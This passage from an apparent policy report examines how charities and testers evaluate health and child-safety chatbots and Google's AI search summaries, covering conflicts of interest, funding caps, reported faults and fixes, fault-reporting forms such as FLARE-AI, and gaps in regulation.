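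A professional body's concern for its members' jobs could bias its evaluation of a chatbot in either direction, since some members will lose work to the chatbot and others will earn more by using it. The simplest check is to mix practitioners' answers with the chatbot's and mark them all without knowing who wrote each one. If a college of dietitians finds that 15% of a chatbot's answers leave out an important question, the public needs to know whether the figure for dietitians is 2% or 20%. A professional body may not want to publish that figure, and its reluctance would itself be a sign of the conflict of interest.

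Some testers sell a competing product. Nelson (2026) describes repeated failures of ChatGPT's parental alerts in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a post on the blog of BrightCanary, which sells its own child-safety product. Parents have good reason to discount this account, yet Common Sense and the Center later reported similar failures. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a result rather than assume it is false. A charity that has built its own chatbot should leave that chatbot out of any ranking it publishes, or have another organisation run the whole comparison.

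The hardest conflict of interest to avoid is using experts who also advise developers. OpenAI alone has worked with hundreds of health experts on its benchmarks, and a rare disease may have only a handful of leading clinicians. A psychiatrist who helped write a developer's rubric would partly be judging their own work if they marked that developer's chatbot. But a charity that excluded everyone with such experience would lose some of the people who know most about how these systems fail. It could instead let them explain the developer's methods and suggest questions, and leave the marking to others.

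Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Assessors who come from AI companies may also still own shares that they cannot yet sell. A helpline nurse is unlikely to have either conflict of interest, but an engineer whom a charity hires to run the tests could well have both.

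### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on where it appears. The institute states on the page with its ChatGPT rating that its funders include makers of products it evaluates. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, repeats this. Readers of either could take the funding into account, unlike the groups that joined the California campaign without knowing who sponsored it. A useful disclosure would also list funding amounts, unpaid partnerships and any joint campaigning. The AEF-1 standard for external evaluations already provides a format for some of this information.

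Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure, so a group may also cap what it takes. With a limit of 10% of income, no single company could give the institute more than $2 million a year, and losing that would hurt the institute but not close it. Six companies with similar interests could still each give 10%, so the group also needs a limit on the industry's total. A cap based on a charity's whole income doesn't protect the testing team, because a gift worth 5% of a large cancer charity's budget could pay for all of its AI testing, and the testers would know their work depended on it. The charity should apply the limit to the testing budget, or pay the core staff from general donations.

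A rule barring funders from governance has to cover anyone who can hire the testers, cancel a test or delay publication. Advisory boards often have none of these powers. The institute could close two gaps in its rule by adding a waiting period of a year or two for former employees and by extending the rule to every company it tests.

Publishing the method in advance helps prevent a group from changing its questions or pass mark once it sees the results. It might also have prevented the argument over parental alerts. If the institute had announced how long it would wait after linking accounts, OpenAI could have objected before the test, and would have had less excuse for objecting afterwards. Because a company could use advance details to prepare for the test, a charity can publish its rubric, pass marks, number of tries and account settings, but deposit the questions with a university until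 the results come out.

None of this helps a group that can't find money anywhere else. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million to $50 million a year for spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, the range they gave in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would replace assessors after a set period with one company and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

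The fund's main advantage is that a company could not punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing its grant. The company could still stop paying into the fund, unless the law required it to contribute. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That might get the fund started sooner, but it would also give the companies strong influence over its first rules.

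OpenAI has accepted some of these principles on a smaller scale. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026), it pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish negative and inconclusive findings. That promise is valuable because a funder's influence is most likely to go unnoticed when a study is never published. But $2 million is only a tenth of what the institute spends in a year.

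A pooled fund for domain groups would be affordable. Marking a test the size of Full Fact's takes about 642 hours, which costs roughly $26,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. Just 5% of one company's $10 million contribution would pay for 19 such tests. The obstacle is eligibility, because Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a record in red teaming and strong internal security. Those requirements suit firms that look for dangerous capabilities but would exclude nearly every disease charity. Replacing assessors regularly would also be difficult where only one charity runs a helpline for the disease. To attract these groups, a fund would have to accept their knowledge of patients as a qualification and let a technical partner meet the security rules for them.

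## What happens after a fault is reported

Patients benefit from a charity's tests only if the company then corrects the product. In January 2026 the Guardian published health charities' objections to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Four charities contributed examples, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*.

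| Subject of the search | Charity | Fault in the summary | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet with pancreatic cancer | Pancreatic Cancer UK | Told patients to avoid high-fat foods | Patients who are already losing weight may lose more |
| Normal results for liver blood tests | British Liver Trust | Listed numbers with little context | People with serious liver disease may think they are well and skip follow-up care |
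| Tests for vaginal cancer | The Eve Appeal | Named the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer | Someone with symptoms may rely on a clear pap test |
| Psychosis and eating disorders | Mind | Gave advice that Mind considered dangerous | People may not seek treatment |

A specialist could correct the first and third faults with one sentence each, but the liver example takes more explaining. The summary took no account of a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. In *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a Guardian article reprinted by the Irish Examiner, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust said that a liver function test is a collection of tests. The numbers in bold might not be the right ones for the reader's test. People with serious liver disease can also get normal results, so even a summary with every number right would need a warning.

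Rosie Weatherley, who manages Mind's information content, later gave her team 20 minutes to try searches that people with mental health problems tend to use. Within two minutes, she got a summary that described starvation as healthy, and a colleague got one that described her imagined stalker as real. This was red teaming by people who knew what to type, so it shows how quickly specialists could find faults but doesn't provide a failure rate.

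### Google's reply and the removals

Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google also said that high-quality websites supported the information. Google's clinicians and the charity could both be right about the liver tests, since every number in the summary might match a good website even though the summary lacked the warning. That defence doesn't work for the pap test, which is the wrong test.

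On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. A reworded search, "lft reference range", still produced a summary. The newspaper sent Google the new examples. Several hours after the article appeared, TechCrunch found that the reworded searches no longer produced summaries either, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

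Google would not comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell whether it made a general rule about liver tests or blocked individual searches as journalists reported them. Patients word their searches in many ways, so if the blocked wordings made up 30% of searches on the subject, the other 70% could still produce the same bad summary. Removing a summary also doesn't guarantee better information. Gizmodo found that the original searches now returned excerpts from ordinary web pages, which could list the same numbers without a warning.

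Google left up summaries about cancer and mental health, saying that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* found that a search about vaginal cancer still produced a summary, but that it now got the pap test right. A lasting correction would be better for patients than a removal, but one search can't show that the correction lasted, because the summaries vary. If the error had appeared in 30% of searches and Google had changed nothing, one search would still have had a 70% chance of not showing the error, while ten freshly generated summaries would have had only about a 3% chance of all being free of it (0.7^10).

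The charities also objected to how Google warns readers about its summaries. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted a much more prominent disclaimer, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google replied that its disclaimer was clear and that the summaries often included advice to seek medical attention. A more prominent disclaimer might lead some patients to check with a nurse, but they still wouldn't know which sentence to doubt.

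### The July 2026 test of the same product

Six months later, the institute run by Common Sense Media, whose funders include Google's competitor Anthropic, gave Google's AI search features its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". Testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15 and recorded more than 2,600 interactions between 19 May and 1 July. They tested AI Overview and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search.

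For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts that they thought called for a crisis hotline or medical referral. AI Overview gave one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. The pass mark was 95%. Across all the prompts about eating disorders, the figures were 38% and 65%, and for psychosis they were 47% and 89%. Both features sometimes recommended a helpline that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had closed in 2023.

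Common Sense Media argues that Google could fix AI Overview, because AI Mode gave better results. That is probably true of some faults, but AI Mode did better partly because it uses earlier searches from the same session. Doing the same in AI Overview would mean using more of a child's search history.

Google said the testing was "narrow and ambiguous", according to The Next Web. The objection has some force for single searches. A tester typed "I feel better after I vomit", and AI Overview replied that this was completely normal, which would be a fair answer to someone with food poisoning. The tester had already made several searches about weight loss and body image, but AI Overview answers each search separately. The objection is much weaker for explicit statements such as "I'm going to end it all tonight", which AI Overview missed 29% of the time.

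The July results do not prove that Google had fixed nothing since Mind complained about psychosis and eating disorders in January. The institute asked different questions, on American children's accounts, and these figures measure referrals to help, not the accuracy of the advice. Nobody appears to have published a full retest of the charities' original searches.

### Mind's commission

Mind (2026) announced a year-long commission on AI and mental health on 20 February and launched it on 9 July. The commission's ten board members include a researcher with lived experience of mental health problems, a psychiatrist, a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and Mind's chief executive. They are studying how AI affects inequality and the way people seek help, and how to keep those people safe.

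The commission has no results yet. According to Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission*, it was due to collect evidence until November 2026, publish an interim report in January 2027 and finish in July 2027. Its planned end is 18 months after the Guardian's first articles, and Google had already redesigned its search box around AI in May 2026. The commission is therefore better suited to recommending rules than to getting a particular summary corrected.

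At the launch, Mind published figures from a survey it had commissioned. Of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year, 60% had used them instead of formal support such as talking therapy. Among those who had done so, 31% preferred AI and 18% couldn't get formal support. Removing a bad chatbot would leave the people who couldn't get formal support with little to replace it.

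Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) also reports that nearly 10% of the safeguarding concerns the charity had received since January involved AI, compared with none before 2026. The rise is suspiciously sudden, since people were already using chatbots for support in 2025. Staff and callers may have begun to mention AI after the January publicity. The charity could check by searching its older case notes for the names of chatbots.

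### Reporting to the company in private

Press coverage got Google to act within days, but only on the examples that journalists had printed. A group can also go to the company before publishing. Common Sense Media sent Google a draft of its assessment and invited factual corrections. Google said it had since made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media did not verify them before publishing. A private report gives a company the chance to fix a fault before it is publicized, but the company may fix only the examples in the draft.

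Sometimes the company asks for criticism. Google asked the US National Academy of Medicine to convene a panel to evaluate AI-written answers about nutrition, according to the Academy's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI*. The panel compares them with human experts' answers without knowing which are which. Google will use the feedback to refine its research on language models, and the Academy will publish what it learns in a peer-reviewed journal. The panel can therefore reach developers directly, which no newspaper can. But Google decided whom to invite, and a general nutrition panel might never look at diet in pancreatic cancer.

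### Regulators and courts

A regulator has already forced Google to change AI Overviews, though to benefit publishers. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let websites keep their content out of the summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google said it would offer the controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*), which suggests that one country's regulator can change the product everywhere.

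A charity with a website can use these controls too, but patients might then get worse advice. If Pancreatic Cancer UK withdrew its pages, Google would have to base its summary on other sources, some of which may recommend a low-fat diet.

A Google AI summary wrongly described a German publishing house as running subscription scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* explains that the AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher sent a cease-and-desist letter, got no adequate response, and went to court. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable for the false statements, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own words because it made claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages. Security Management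 reports that Google plans to appeal.

The ruling weakens Google's defence that a summary links to reputable sources, at least in Germany and where the summary goes beyond those sources. But the publisher could sue because the false statement was about the publisher, whereas bad dietary advice doesn't defame a cancer charity. A patient harmed by the advice would have a more direct claim, but would have to prove what the summary said, that they followed it and that it made them ill. Few patients keep a screenshot, and the same search may produce a different answer the next day.

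### The business that built on the model

Many people use AI models through another company's product, which that company can withdraw immediately. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended access to its models for the bear's maker, FoloToy, and FoloToy stopped selling its products. FoloToy resumed sales about a week later, saying it had strengthened its safeguards.

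PIRG could complain to two companies, and each had a reason to act. The toymaker depends on parents' trust, and OpenAI could enforce its own rules by cutting off a small customer while losing little revenue. Google makes both the model and the search engine, so there is no outside model supplier to complain to. The toy's quick return to sale shows how little time an outside group may have to buy the revised product and test it again.

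The organisation responsible for a faulty system can itself be a charity. In 2023, as the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline, it was promoting a chatbot called Tessa for people at risk of eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day, weigh herself every week and measure her body fat with callipers. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa down within about a day of her post.

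Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten answers. The company that ran Tessa added generative AI later, and NEDA said it had not known about the change. A charity that offers a chatbot therefore needs a contract that requires notice of such changes and should repeat its tests after each one. NEDA fixed the fault faster than Google did because it could switch the product off, but callers then had neither the chatbot nor the helpline.

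### What a useful report contains

Most people who find a fault can't get a newspaper to publicise it, so they need a form or an address to send it to. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults. The number of fields ranged from seven to 53, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many accepted only security problems. Google's AI security programme, for instance, sends complaints about content elsewhere. A nurse who uses the wrong company form, even if they fill it in correctly, might never reach anyone responsible for health answers.

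FLARE-AI, the proposed replacement, is an open-source form that can send one report to several developers, fault databases and security agencies. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the fault, and whether the fault involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear.

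The first six fields below are the core of the report and the rest are optional. The invented entries show how a charity might report the low-fat fault.

| Field | Example entry | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The charity's helpline manager | Follow-up questions |
| System | AI Overview in Google Search, on a phone | Finding the right product and team |
| Type of fault | No known harm yet, no malicious use | Treating it as a hazard, not a security attack |
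| Description | Tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fat | Understanding the error |
| Impact | Physical harm, severe for the patient | Deciding how urgent it is |
| Date and time | 3 March, 10.15 | Finding the version in use |
| Session identifier | A link to the conversation, if there is one | Finding the company's own record |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact search and account settings | Seeing the fault for themselves |
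| Frequency | 12 of 60 searches | Telling a rare fault from a common one |
| People affected | Patients and those who cook for them | Judging who is at risk |
| Location | United Kingdom | Checking local rules and advice |
| Policy broken | Google's stricter standard for health topics | Linking the fault to a rule the company accepts |
| Evidence | Screenshots, each with a caption | Confirming what the patient saw |
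| Publication plans | Warn patients today, publish the test in 30 days | Knowing how long there is to respond |

Despite the first row, contact details are optional, so a patient can report anonymously. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted a field for what the system should have done. For a charity, this may be the most valuable field. Unless the report explains that patients need enzyme capsules, an engineer who reads that the advice on fat is wrong might just add "consult your doctor".

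The FLARE-AI form suits experts better than patients. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including AI companies, universities and the child-safety group Thorn, but no disease charity. They tested early versions on security researchers, who are used to such forms. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. A helpline could fill in the form for its callers and combine, say, 20 similar complaints into one strong report.

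### No duty to reply

FLARE-AI lets companies send progress updates to the person who reported a fault, but participation is voluntary. The system also does not format reports for regulators. A company can therefore ignore a complete report that includes screenshots and a failure rate.

The reporting process also has no deadline. Security researchers partly solved this problem by setting their own. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details. Charities could do the same with a shorter limit. Secrecy protects users when publication would help a hacker, but patients gain nothing from 90 days of silence about bad dietary advice. A charity can warn patients immediately and still give the company two weeks to reply before publishing a full test.

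Nobody is required to check that a fix works. The charity can do so itself if it sets dates for retesting in advance, such as one month and six months after the company's reply. It should repeat the original searches and add an equal number of rewordings that it has never shown the company, which serve the same purpose as a benchmark's hidden questions. Retesting takes staff time that a charity may not have, so a regulator could reasonably make the company pay an outside tester to do it.

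No regulator is clearly responsible for making a company correct errors in ordinary health advice from a chatbot or search summary, and this is the largest gap. By contrast, the FDA could refuse to approve a drug, and the UK's competition authority could impose terms on Google because of Google's power over publishers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but only for high-risk systems, which usually don't include general chatbots. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* records that 115 British health charities and other organisations signed an open letter on the problem.

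A regulator could not practically approve every answer in advance, since each search produces a new one. Ordering removals whenever a charity complained could do harm, since Google says the vast majority of its health summaries are accurate, and a charity's own advice can be out of date. A more modest law could require companies to reply to a documented report within a fixed time, say what they had changed and pay for a retest. The regulator would then need to step in only if the company and the charity still disagreed, and could ask independent clinicians to decide.
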